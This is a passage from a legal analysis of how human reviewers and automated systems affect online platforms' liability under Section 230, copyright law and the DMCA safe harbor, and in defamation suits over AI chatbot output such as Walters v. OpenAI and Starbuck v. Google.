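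Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Sophia Cope objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services will delete lawful speech to avoid years of litigation. She quotes the full Ninth Circuit's statement in *Roommates.com* that the statute must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 panel cites *Roommates.com* several times but not that passage. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick recalls the warning in *Roommates.com* about "death by ten thousand duck-bites" and counts more than 3,000 suits that can now go forward.

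The ruling changes less than these criticisms imply. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, and a firm can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, although the judge refused Meta's request to do so in a related group of claims. The Ninth Circuit had also never held that defendants had a right to an immediate appeal.

Using human reviewers adds to a firm's legal risk in close cases. To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff has to allege that the firm helped create the unlawful content, and an editorial staff's edits, comments and internal messages can support that allegation. If the judge wrongly lets the claim proceed, the firm must pay for discovery and perhaps a trial before an appeals court can correct the error. Richie went through a jury trial before the Sixth Circuit ruled that Section 230 had protected him. It is unknown how often human review adds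 to legal fees in this way. Software that ranks or rewrites posts also leaves records that plaintiffs could use, and the claims against Meta concern the design of its products, not its moderators' work.

The panel also denied Meta's request to halt the trial, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). By November, Meta, TikTok and Google were suing California over a newer law that bars platforms from offering personalized feeds to children under 16. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrides it, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson*, a company that persuades a court that its feed is its own speech loses Section 230 protection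 for that feed. The companies can for now make both arguments in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents still extend Section 230 to recommendations.

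## Copyright: when a person's selection makes the firm the infringer

Copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, starts from strict liability. Anyone who copies or publicly displays a protected work without permission infringes, even if they honestly believed they had a license. That rule alone would not penalize checking. Since 1995, however, American courts have first asked whether the firm made the copy or a user made it with the firm's equipment, and an employee's click can lead a court to find that the firm made it.

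Suppose the business-listing site lets owners upload photographs, and some upload professional photographers' work without paying for it. The site could post every upload automatically, have an employee glance at each one first, or have an employee pick the most attractive ones for its home page. Appeals courts have considered versions of all three.

### Who made the copy

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology had posted writings by its founder to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet provider, ran computers that stored the messages for some days and passed them on automatically. A federal judge in California accepted that copyright is a strict liability law but still required "some element of volition or causation". He found that element missing when someone else uses the defendant's system to make a copy. Without that requirement, every computer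 that relayed the messages around the world would have infringed.

Courts now call this the volitional-conduct requirement, although it concerns causation more than intention. In the Ninth Circuit's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2019), Judge McKeown explained that a copyright owner must show that the firm exercised control beyond the general operation of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. She quoted Justice Scalia's observation that such cases usually depend on whether the defendant or its customers selected the content. A firm whose reviewers approve photographs can easily appear to have selected them.

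The Fourth Circuit dealt with that problem in *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004). LoopNet ran a website where brokers advertised commercial property. It posted their text automatically, but an employee looked at each photograph for a few seconds to check that it showed commercial property and had no obvious sign of belonging to someone else. The employee then either deleted the photograph or clicked "accept" to post it. LoopNet received about 250 listings with photographs each day, so at five seconds a listing the job would have taken about 20 minutes. By 2001 CoStar, a property information company, had found more than 300 of its photographs among the roughly 33,000 on the site.

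Judge Niemeyer, writing for the majority, ruled that LoopNet had not made the copies. He compared LoopNet to a copy shop owner who posts a guard at the door to turn away customers with obviously copyrighted works. LoopNet's employee exercised volition in blocking photographs but did not seek out or select any for copying. LoopNet also compared some new uploads side by side with photographs that CoStar had complained about. Niemeyer refused to hold this closer check against LoopNet because CoStar had asked for it.

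Judge Gregory dissented because no photograph could appear until an employee chose to accept it, which he considered volition in the ordinary sense of the word. He imagined a printed *LoopNet Magazine* whose intern receives a reader's picture of the Flatiron Building, likes it, corrects the format and sends it to print, without recognizing it as Edward Steichen's 1905 photograph. Gregory thought the magazine would plainly be liable, however briefly the intern had looked at the picture. He also cited a 1997 Ohio ruling against a bulletin board that encouraged uploads and had employees view every file before making it public.

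Gregory is persuasive about what choosing means, but under his rule LoopNet could have avoided direct liability by no longer having a person review photographs and posting them automatically, as it did with text. He believed *Netcom* was meant to protect operators with no realistic way to monitor content. But his test depended on whether the posting was automatic, so it would also have protected a firm that could have checked the content and decided not to.

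Niemeyer, writing for the majority, called the employee's look "so cursory as to be insignificant". That reasoning gives little protection to a firm whose reviewers spend ten minutes tracing where a photograph came from. His other point, that the employee was only keeping photographs out, is a better basis for the ruling because it applies however long the review takes.

### The photographs Zillow's moderators picked

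VHT, the largest professional real estate photography studio in the United States, licensed its photographs to brokers and agents for selling particular properties. The brokers, agents and listing services sent the photographs to Zillow, a property website, in digital feeds. VHT sued Zillow in 2015 over two uses that it said exceeded its licenses.

The first was on Zillow's main listing pages, which kept showing some photographs after a property sold. Each supplier certified whether Zillow could keep a photograph indefinitely or only while the property was for sale, and Zillow's software followed the certification. When several suppliers sent the same photograph, the software prioritized a copy with permanent rights. McKeown ruled that the suppliers had selected these photographs, so Zillow had not directly infringed any of the 54,257 in dispute.

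The second was Digs, a home-improvement section where people could search for pictures of rooms by feature, such as a marble countertop. When a user saved a photograph that came with permanent rights, the software queued it for a moderator, who might select it and tag its features, which made it searchable by everyone. Before the launch, moderators from an outside company, Samasource, had picked about 20,000 images from Zillow's database. According to the trial judge's 2017 order in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc. et al*, 870 of those were VHT's.

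A jury found that Zillow had directly infringed 28,125 photographs on Digs. The trial judge upheld that finding for 3,921 photographs that moderators had selected and tagged and that Zillow had displayed, and he set aside nearly all the rest. The Ninth Circuit agreed. It found no direct infringement of 2,093 photographs that Digs displayed because users had saved them. The possibility that a moderator might later select one of these photographs did not make Zillow the cause of its display.

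So Zillow was directly liable for the photographs its moderators chose, but not for the tens of thousands that its software handled. This contrast carries less authority than it seems to, because Zillow did not dispute on appeal that it was the volitional actor for the 3,921 photographs, as Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, points out. It argued only that making them searchable was fair use, a defense for certain unlicensed uses. The Ninth Circuit therefore did not have to decide whether tagging a photograph that a user had already saved was enough to make Zillow the cause of its display. It also did not consider whether using an outside company's moderators could make Zillow less responsible for their choices, as hiring a contractor had helped CompuServe.

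The fair use defense failed mainly because Digs showed whole photographs for much the same purpose as the originals. The moderators' choices also counted slightly against Zillow, because courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones and McKeown found it significant that the moderators had picked the most creative photographs.

Zillow might still have been liable if it had replaced the moderators with an image-recognition program. A program that searches the company's database for attractive kitchens is arguably selecting photographs on the company's behalf, although Zillow could reply that the program was part of the general operation of its website. VHT asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the volitional-conduct rule protects firms whose automated systems copy material that no user requested, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

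The jury had awarded VHT more than $8.27 million, which the trial judge reduced to about $4 million. The Ninth Circuit then overturned the finding that Zillow had infringed willfully. Willful infringement can raise the maximum award to $150,000 per work. Zillow had tracked the rights its suppliers claimed, and when VHT complained in July 2014, Zillow promptly asked to see the relevant contracts. Judge McKeown concluded that Zillow had reasonably believed it was acting lawfully.

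She sent the case back to determine whether VHT's photographs formed a single compilation, in which case VHT could recover only one statutory award. In the Western District of Washington's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the trial judge decided that they did not. He found that Zillow had infringed 388 photographs innocently before July 10, 2014, and another 2,312 non-innocently after that date. He awarded $200 for each photograph in the first group and $800 for each in the second, a total of $1,927,200. *VHT v. Zillow* (D'Angelo, 2022) notes that VHT also received actual damages for other photographs that did not qualify for statutory awards. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the statutory award in *VHT v. Zillow* (2023).

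That award averages about $714 per photograph. At the same rate, the 870 VHT photographs in the launch set would cost about $620,000, or $31 for each of the 20,000 images the moderators picked. Awards vary widely, so this is only a rough guide, but paying someone to look at a photograph costs far less than $31, and the legal cost of choosing one could easily exceed the labor cost for a firm in Zillow's position. However, these moderators selected photographs for their appeal and left questions of ownership to the software, so the case shows a penalty on curation more clearly than a penalty on checking.

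### Whose decision put the post online

A firm may have a defense even if it made the copy itself or is liable for a user's copying. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created safe harbors for online services, and section 512(c) protects hosts from paying damages. To qualify, a host must show that the infringement resulted from storage "at the direction of a user". It must not know that the material infringes or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent (red-flag knowledge). If it learns of either, it must remove the material promptly. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It must also act on valid takedown notices and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts.

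A human reviewer can weaken the host's position on the first three conditions. A copyright owner can argue that the reviewer, not the user, put the material online, that the reviewer saw the infringement, or that the review process amounted to control. Section 512(m) lets a host qualify for the safe harbor without monitoring its service, but it gives hosts that do monitor no protection like the one Section 230(c)(2) gives for good-faith removal. A host that loses the safe harbor can still argue that it did not infringe, which is how LoopNet won.

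The first condition caused trouble for LiveJournal, a social network made up of user-run communities, in the Ninth Circuit's *Mavrix Photographs, LLC v. LiveJournal, Inc.* (2017). Its most popular community, a celebrity gossip forum called "Oh No They Didn't!", drew 52 million page views a month in 2010. LiveJournal hired one of the volunteer moderators, Brendan Delzer, to run the forum full time so it could sell advertising there. Users submitted posts to a queue, and the moderators published about a third of them. They screened for copyright infringement, pornography and harassment, and also rejected gossip that was old or uninteresting. Mavrix, a celebrity photo agency, sued over 20 photographs in seven posts without having sent LiveJournal any takedown notices.

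The trial judge ruled for LiveJournal because users had submitted the photographs. Judge Paez, writing for the appeals court, thought the trial judge should have asked who made the photographs publicly accessible. The answer depended first on whether the moderators were LiveJournal's agents. LiveJournal gave them criteria, and Delzer supervised them and removed those who performed badly. He also added a European moderator so that someone could work while the others slept. But all the moderators except Delzer were unpaid, could leave when they liked and could reject posts for their own reasons.

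After LiveJournal removed a post over a copyright complaint, the user who had posted it protested that the moderators had "checked and approved" it. Paez treated this as evidence that users believed the moderators acted for the company. LiveJournal's supervision of its moderators counted against it, as Prodigy's supervision of its Board Leaders had.

If the moderators were agents, a jury would have to decide whether they had merely helped make users' posts accessible or had done so much that the posting was LiveJournal's own. Paez counted automatic reformatting as merely helping with access, along with some manual screening for infringement or pornography, such as LoopNet's quick look. He doubted that "extensive, manual, and substantive" review qualified but left that question for trial. The ruling therefore does not establish that a host loses the safe harbor whenever people approve posts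 in advance, although Davis Wright Tremaine summarized it for clients under the title *9th Circuit Holds Website Can Lose DMCA Safe Harbor by Using Moderators* (2017). According to a commentary on WILMap, Stanford's collection of intermediary liability law, the court misapplied its own precedent on this point.

LiveJournal is a poor example of a firm that the law punished for being careful. Under the forum's rules, users were supposed to include pictures in their posts instead of linking to them, and Mavrix presented evidence, which LiveJournal disputed, that about 84% of the posts contained infringing material. But Paez's questions would be just as awkward for a site whose moderators worked hard to keep infringing photographs out.

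Pre-approval also complicated the question of whether LiveJournal knew of the infringement, because it meant there were moderators for a plaintiff to question, unlike on a site that posts automatically. Some of the photographs carried the watermark "Mavrixonline.com", so a moderator who looked at them may have had a strong hint about who owned them. Delzer did not remember approving the posts, and LiveJournal had no way to find out which moderator had. In the Ninth Circuit the host must prove that it meets every condition of the safe harbor, so the missing records hurt LiveJournal more than Mavrix.

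### What Vimeo's employees knew and controlled

Vimeo, a video-sharing site, did not approve videos in advance. In 2012 users uploaded about 43,000 a day, or nearly 600 for each of the company's 74 employees. Staff liked or commented on some videos, placed some on a "Staff Picks" channel, and removed others that software or users had flagged. Record companies sued in 2009 over videos that used their music. When the Second Circuit decided *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* in 2025, 281 videos remained in dispute, and employees had interacted with all of them.

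Judge Leval ruled that the employees did not have red-flag knowledge. The record companies had to show that the employees knew facts that made it obvious that the music was under copyright, the user had no license, and the video was not fair use. Vimeo did not contest the first point. But a person watching a video can't tell whether the user bought a license, and Vimeo had begun selling music licenses in 2011.

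On fair use, Leval pointed to a 2023 Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. More than 40 copyright and art law professors had supported one side and about 18 intellectual property professors the other, and the justices had split seven to two. Because experts disagreed about that case, Leval could not expect untrained employees to know whether a lip-sync video was lawful.

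Under this standard, an employee can watch a whole video set to a famous song without giving the firm red-flag knowledge. Expert reviewers create more risk, because a copyright owner can try to prove that a particular employee knew the music business or copyright law, and the test then becomes what would have been obvious to someone with that expertise. The record companies tried to show such expertise by noting that Vimeo's lawyers had told employees not to use copyrighted music in their videos and that Vimeo had warned users that doing so was generally infringement. Leval rejected the argument and doubted that even an expert could spot an unlicensed song. The added risk from hiring specialists is therefore probably small, but it still gives firms a reason to prefer reviewers who know less.

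The Second Circuit also differs from the Ninth in requiring the copyright owner to prove that the host had knowledge or control. A host there is therefore hurt less if its reviewers can't remember what they saw.

The record companies also argued that Vimeo controlled its users' videos by making editorial judgments about them. Leval replied that every host can remove material, so control must mean something more, which his court calls "substantial influence" over users. He contrasted Vimeo with LiveJournal, whose moderators reviewed every post before publication and rejected nearly two-thirds. Vimeo's staff picks left users free to post what they wished and affected only a tiny percentage of videos. Its bans on pornography and recordings of video games were somewhat more intrusive, but Leval did not think Congress meant to penalize a site for avoiding illegality or appealing to particular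 tastes.

The listing site could probably check a 1% sample of the owners' photographs without endangering its protection for the other 99%, but reviewing every photograph before publication might endanger its protection. This is a milder moderator's dilemma than Prodigy's because a little checking is safe, but a host still takes more risk by checking everything.

Leval suggested why Congress might have wanted this. Requiring a passive host to search for infringement would be ruinously expensive, but a host that already pays people to examine every post for its own business purposes could have them look for infringement too, at a "relatively modest incremental expense". In the model of approval, the firm already pays the reviewer's wages, so the additional check adds little to c.

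This justification is hard to reconcile with the first half of his opinion. If even a copyright expert can't tell by watching a video whether a song is licensed, checking for infringement takes research, which would be very expensive for 43,000 videos a day. The cheap alternative is to reject every video that contains recognizable music, including licensed and lawful uses. Leval's argument works better for photographs with a visible watermark than for music in home videos.

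On rehearing in September 2025, the Second Circuit reached the same result but emphasized that a host can also have the required control by encouraging users to infringe. Leval had earlier seen some merit in the argument that Vimeo should lose the safe harbor because it had promoted lip-sync videos, but the record companies had not made that argument on appeal.

Vimeo's victory took 15 years, as Goldman notes in *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years*. The original complaint listed 199 videos. In 2013 the trial judge found a factual dispute about what Vimeo knew for 55 videos that employees had interacted with, but dismissed the claims over the others, apart from those containing recordings made before 1972. Employees' likes and comments helped to prolong the case by giving the record companies enough evidence to continue, though not enough to win.

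### Choosing, promoting and screening out

The table separates Zillow's two uses because they had different outcomes.

| Case | What people did | What the machine did | Rule applied | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopNet (2004) | Glanced at each photograph, then accepted or deleted it | Added accepted photographs to the broker's listing | Volitional conduct | LoopNet |
| Mavrix (2017) | Published about a third of submitted posts | Held submissions in a queue | Safe harbor: agency and storage at a user's direction | Mavrix won the appeal; the court ordered a trial |
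| Zillow (2019), main listings | Suppliers chose the photographs; Zillow's staff did not | Displayed them according to the certified rights | Volitional conduct | Zillow |
| Zillow (2019), Digs | Selected and tagged 3,921 photographs | Queued saved photographs and ran searches | Volitional conduct, uncontested on appeal; fair use | VHT |
| Vimeo (2025) | Liked, commented on or promoted videos already online | Posted uploads and flagged some for review | Safe harbor: knowledge and control | Vimeo |

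Choosing material for the firm's own display is the riskiest of these acts. Promoting something a user has already made public is less risky, but not reliably safe. In 2012, the Second Circuit found it a close question whether the safe harbor still applied when YouTube's staff picked videos by hand for syndication. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge approved only processes that ran "without manual intervention".

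Screening out submissions is mostly safe. Niemeyer protected it in LoopNet's case, Paez accepted some of it, and Leval saw Vimeo's content bans as ordinary website design. But a reviewer who rejects most submissions is also choosing what remains. If the listing site's reviewer deletes the 2% of photographs that carry another firm's watermark, she resembles LoopNet's guard at the door. She may click the same two buttons to keep only the prettiest third, but then she is doing what LiveJournal's moderators did.

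A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the site to post uploads automatically and have people remove bad ones afterward, using narrow written criteria. Infringing photographs would then stay up until somebody noticed them. These cases are more likely to lead sites to make this change than to stop using reviewers altogether.

### What Cox v. Sony changes

A host can also be liable for helping its users infringe. Under the test the Ninth Circuit applied in Zillow's case, a host was contributorily liable if it knew about specific infringing material, could take simple measures to stop the harm and did nothing. Zillow avoided contributory liability for most of the photographs because VHT had listed them by street address, which did not identify particular image files. Under such a test, if a reviewer recognized an infringing photograph, the firm could be liable for failing to act.

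The Supreme Court narrowed contributory copyright liability on March 25, 2026, in record companies' case against Cox, an internet provider whose customers downloaded music illegally. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), seven justices joined an opinion that limits this liability to firms that induce infringement or provide a service tailored to it. Knowing that customers may infringe is no longer enough to make a firm liable, a change that Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes as upending decades of lower-court decisions. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would have kept a broader test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

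The decision makes it safer for a firm to have employees look at what users post, because what they learn is much less likely to make the firm contributorily liable. A firm can still be vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise infringement and a direct financial interest in it. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that the Fourth Circuit had already ruled for Cox on vicarious liability and that the Supreme Court reviewed only contributory liability. The decision also doesn't change direct liability for photographs that a firm's own moderators select.

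*Cox* may therefore widen the legal gap between automatic posting and human selection. Suppose that before *Cox*, a firm had a 0.5% chance of having to pay for an infringing photograph that its software posted, mostly because it might ignore a complaint, and a 1% chance if an employee had selected the photograph. If *Cox* cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, human selection goes from doubling the firm's risk to multiplying it by ten. These figures are invented, and no court has yet worked through the comparison. A firm whose reviewers only remove photographs would avoid the higher risk as long as other courts follow LoopNet's majority.

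## What a reviewer knows, the firm knows

Since *Cox*, an employee's knowledge has mattered less in copyright cases, but it can still decide a defamation case. American law generally requires a defamed person to prove fault, which depends on what people at the firm knew or suspected and how carefully they worked. When software writes a false statement and nobody reads it before publication, the plaintiff may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. These rules matter when Section 230 does not protect the firm, and it may not protect a firm whose own model wrote the text.

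### Whose state of mind counts

The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* contained errors about civil rights protests in Montgomery, Alabama. Articles in the newspaper's files contradicted parts of it, but nobody compared the two. The manager who approved the advertisement knew of no errors and trusted the well-known people whose names appeared on it. The Supreme Court held that the articles did not prove that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because actual malice had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing it. The manager's review did not weaken the newspaper's defense, because he had acted in good faith.

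The Delaware Supreme Court applied the same rule to an online publisher in *Page v. Oath* (2022). Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had sued the owner of Yahoo News and HuffPost over articles about his alleged contacts with Russian officials. He alleged malice only by Yahoo, the reporter Michael Isikoff and the company's former chief executive. Other people had written several of the articles, and the trial judge dismissed the claims over those articles partly for that reason. The Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal, citing a Second Circuit decision that requires a plaintiff to identify the individual responsible for a statement and prove that this individual acted with actual malice.

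A plaintiff therefore can't combine what different employees knew. At the business-listing site, an engineer might know that the model confuses people who share a name, and a support agent might know that a particular dentist has complained. If neither is responsible for publishing the summaries, their knowledge may not count.

Courts do not treat a language model as having a state of mind, so for text that nobody read, the plaintiff has to rely on what the people who built, launched or supervise the system knew. Some firms may eventually have very few such people. In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). Under the present rule, a public figure defamed by such a firm might find nobody at the firm whose knowledge counts.

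### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought the first American defamation suit against an AI developer over a hallucination, a falsehood invented by a model. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the website AmmoLand, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the sections of the complaint that he pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it first replied that it could not open links, but after more attempts it generated a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

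In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, after repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact; Walters had admitted he suffered no loss; and he could not prove fault, whether the test was negligence or actual malice.

Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to show actual malice. She found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. An earlier AEI article on the case reported OpenAI's argument that nobody there was aware of the output before Riehl saw it. Nearly every chatbot reply reaches its user before anyone at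 the company is aware of it.

This argument worried a legal clinic at New York University. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, from the university's Engelberg Center, the clinic warned that a test based on real-time awareness could leave people without a remedy even if a tool repeats the same false accusation and the company is "perfectly aware of the problem". To close that gap, some proposals would require firms to block a specific falsehood after they are notified of it.

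OpenAI won on negligence because its expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters neither rebutted this nor offered evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. Showing that no one had reviewed the output would not have been enough. Walters also argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes invent facts. Judge Cason rejected this argument as amounting to strict liability, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains.

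Training and warnings were the precautions that helped OpenAI, and no employee had checked the output. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is large enough to set its own industry standard, while smaller firms might struggle to meet it. By the same reasoning, if no leading firm has people check a certain kind of text, a plaintiff will find it hard to prove that a reasonable firm would have. Following industry custom isn't always a complete defense, though. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few competitors carried them.

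*Walters* is a weak precedent for a firm whose false statement reaches many people who believe it, because the case is one trial judge's ruling about a single reader who did not believe what he read. Inforrm, a media law blog, also calls it doubtful that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI tools more.

### Starbuck v. Google

Fourteen months later, on July 24, 2026, Delaware Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, partly because Starbuck, a public figure, said he had warned the company. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely called him a rapist, a stalker and a participant in the January 6 Capitol riot.

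Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, tagging Google and several of its executives in a post on X. A Google employee contacted him the same day and corresponded with him by email. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that the chatbots generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025.

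Google objected that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters said and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the chatbots' output, and that those people might have done nothing though they could have acted. She noted that courts had hardly considered how the "brought home" rule works for AI. She wrote that building and managing such a system is "certainly a team effort", so she would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for its output.

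Adams made this ruling on the pleadings, before either side had obtained evidence from the other. Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and Delaware law required only that it be possible for him to win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes the state's pleading rules as "unusually permissive". Adams had not seen the letters and did not find that anyone at Google knew anything. To win at trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

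The dates suggest that this may be hard. Both letters came before all 22 statements, so they could have identified a statement only if a chatbot had already made the same accusation. That is plausible for the claim about the Capitol riot, which appears four times in Starbuck's list. But knowing that the riot claim was false would not have let anyone at Google predict that a chatbot would say two months later that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. Cason required awareness of the specific output in dispute. If the Delaware courts do the same, Starbuck may be able to prove malice for only some of the statements.

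Starbuck also relies on chatbot output saying that Google had deliberately biased the chatbot against people Google's executives disliked. Adams would not rule out that the software could accurately describe its own design. Even on this theory, the malice would belong to Google's employees, and the chatbot's output would be evidence of it.

Google's alleged knowledge comes mainly from complaints, including Starbuck's letters, which it would have received even if it employed no reviewers. Answering the complaints did create evidence, since the employee's emails help show that people at Google had heard of the problem. But ignoring Starbuck would also have been risky, because courts can treat a refusal to correct a known error as evidence of malice.

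### One false statement, four histories

The same false sentence can have different legal consequences depending on who read it and what they thought. One example is the listing site's summary that confuses the dentist with a disciplined namesake. If the site is legally responsible for the summary as its own statement and the dentist can prove harm, the level of fault she must prove depends on whether she is a private person or a public figure, such as the host of a national television show. Most states require a private person to prove only negligence.

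| What happened | If she is a public figure | If she is a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the summary | The site probably wins, since nobody knew or suspected the error | She wins if a reasonable site would have checked claims about licenses |
| A reviewer approved it in good faith | The site wins, even if the reviewer was careless | She wins if the reviewer or the review process was careless |
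| A reviewer doubted it but approved it anyway | She wins if she can prove that the doubts were serious | She probably wins, and may get punitive damages |
| The site left it up after she complained | The result depends on who read the complaint, what it proved and when publication occurred | She probably wins if the site could easily have verified the complaint |

A reviewer's good-faith approval doesn't help a public figure's case against the publisher, just as the advertising manager's approval didn't help Sullivan's. Recorded doubts are much more dangerous to the publisher. In 2023 Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit. Dominion had obtained internal messages in which hosts and executives doubted the election-fraud claims the network was broadcasting.

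Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a dentist who is a private person must prove actual malice, not just negligence, to get punitive damages, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. If a reviewer writes "is this the right dentist?" in a note, that could therefore increase the damages as well as the chance that the firm has to pay them.

Whether a complaint can help prove actual malice depends on when it arrives, because the test concerns what the publisher knew when it published. Courts usually treat a web page as published once, when it first goes online, so a later complaint may come too late. A chatbot generates a new statement for each user, so a firm that knows about a falsehood may be liable the next time the chatbot repeats it. People can republish old material too. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit let Representative Devin Nunes pursue a claim against a reporter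 who posted a link to a disputed article after Nunes sued over it.

A negligence rule can make review worthwhile for a firm that would gain almost nothing from it under the actual malice rule. In an invented example, all 500 of the site's false summaries concern public figures, and the site pays $50,000 whenever it loses. If nobody reads the summaries, each has a 0.01% chance of leading to a payment, and the site expects to pay $2,500. Reviewers would catch 400 and approve 100, including five they had recorded serious doubts about. If each of those five has a 10% chance of leading to a payment, expected payments rise to about $25,500.

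The site could avoid most of that increase by telling reviewers to reject anything they seriously doubt. It would then publish 95 false summaries and expect to pay about $475. Reviewers would also reject some true summaries. But review would save the site only about $2,000 in expected payments and cost $33,000 in wages. Actual malice discourages review here mainly because the site expects to pay so little for false summaries that no one has read.

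If all 500 summaries concern private people, a site that checks nothing may look careless. Suppose each false summary then carries a 1% chance of payment, making the expected total $250,000. With review, the 95 summaries that reviewers approved in good faith carry a 0.5% chance each, because the site can show that it took some care. The five they approved despite doubts still carry a 10% chance each. Expected payments fall to $48,750, so review now saves about $200,000, which easily covers the reviewers' wages.

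### The limits on not looking

In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate for office read on television a union member's false accusation against a deputy sheriff, without checking it. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not in itself reckless, and that the plaintiff must show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement. The Court acknowledged the objection that this test "puts a premium on ignorance", but accepted that drawback to protect speech about public affairs.

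However, a publisher can't escape liability simply by testifying that it believed the story. The Court said such testimony would be hard to believe if, for example, the publisher had invented the story or the story was so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it. Adams relied on similar reasoning when she counted the chatbots' alleged invention of sources in Starbuck's favor. The inference is weaker for software because a reporter who invents a source knows it is invented, whereas a model may invent one without anyone at the firm knowing.

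*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) concerned a newspaper that accused a candidate for judge of offering favors to a witness. The newspaper did not interview the witness's sister, who could have confirmed or denied the story, and nobody there listened to a tape the candidate had supplied. The Court upheld the jury's verdict against the newspaper. It distinguished a mere failure to investigate from "purposeful avoidance of the truth", which can prove actual malice.

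A firm might cross that line when it samples its system's output. Suppose the listing site samples its summaries and finds that one in ten of those that mention a lost license is false. The site then knows that its system makes mistakes, but any particular summary is still probably true, so this knowledge alone should not be actual malice. If the site did nothing about the errors, its knowledge would be stronger evidence of negligence. If the sample included a false summary about the television dentist and a manager told staff to stop checking before they confirmed the error, a jury could find that the manager was avoiding the truth.

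The related doctrine of willful blindness applies in other areas of law where liability depends on knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to look for relevant patents without telling the lawyer about the copying.

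Neither doctrine poses much risk to a firm that never sets up human review because it costs too much. Both are more dangerous for a firm that starts a review, finds problems and then cancels it. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer never to start, although a firm could reduce the risk by fixing a sampling schedule in advance and recording ordinary business reasons for any change. Red-flag knowledge raises a similar problem in copyright. Private plaintiffs in defamation cases need these doctrines less because they can argue that the firm should have looked.

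### Duties that begin with knowledge or a promise

Some legal duties begin only when a firm learns something. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they have actual knowledge of it, but does not require them to search for it. A provider that never looks may therefore have nothing to report. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

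A duty that begins with knowledge discourages checking less when the firm can satisfy it easily and with certainty. Under this law, a provider can satisfy the duty by sending a report, and it is protected from most lawsuits over having done so. Several large companies search for such material voluntarily, even though the law on its face penalizes checking. The listing site's reviewer has no equivalent way to satisfy her firm's duty, because nobody can tell her for certain whether the dentist lost her license.

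Other duties begin when a firm undertakes to protect somebody. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, anyone who undertakes to provide protective services to another person must use reasonable care. The provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the provider. Section 324A extends this liability to harm suffered by third parties, and also covers a provider that takes over a duty somebody else owed to them.

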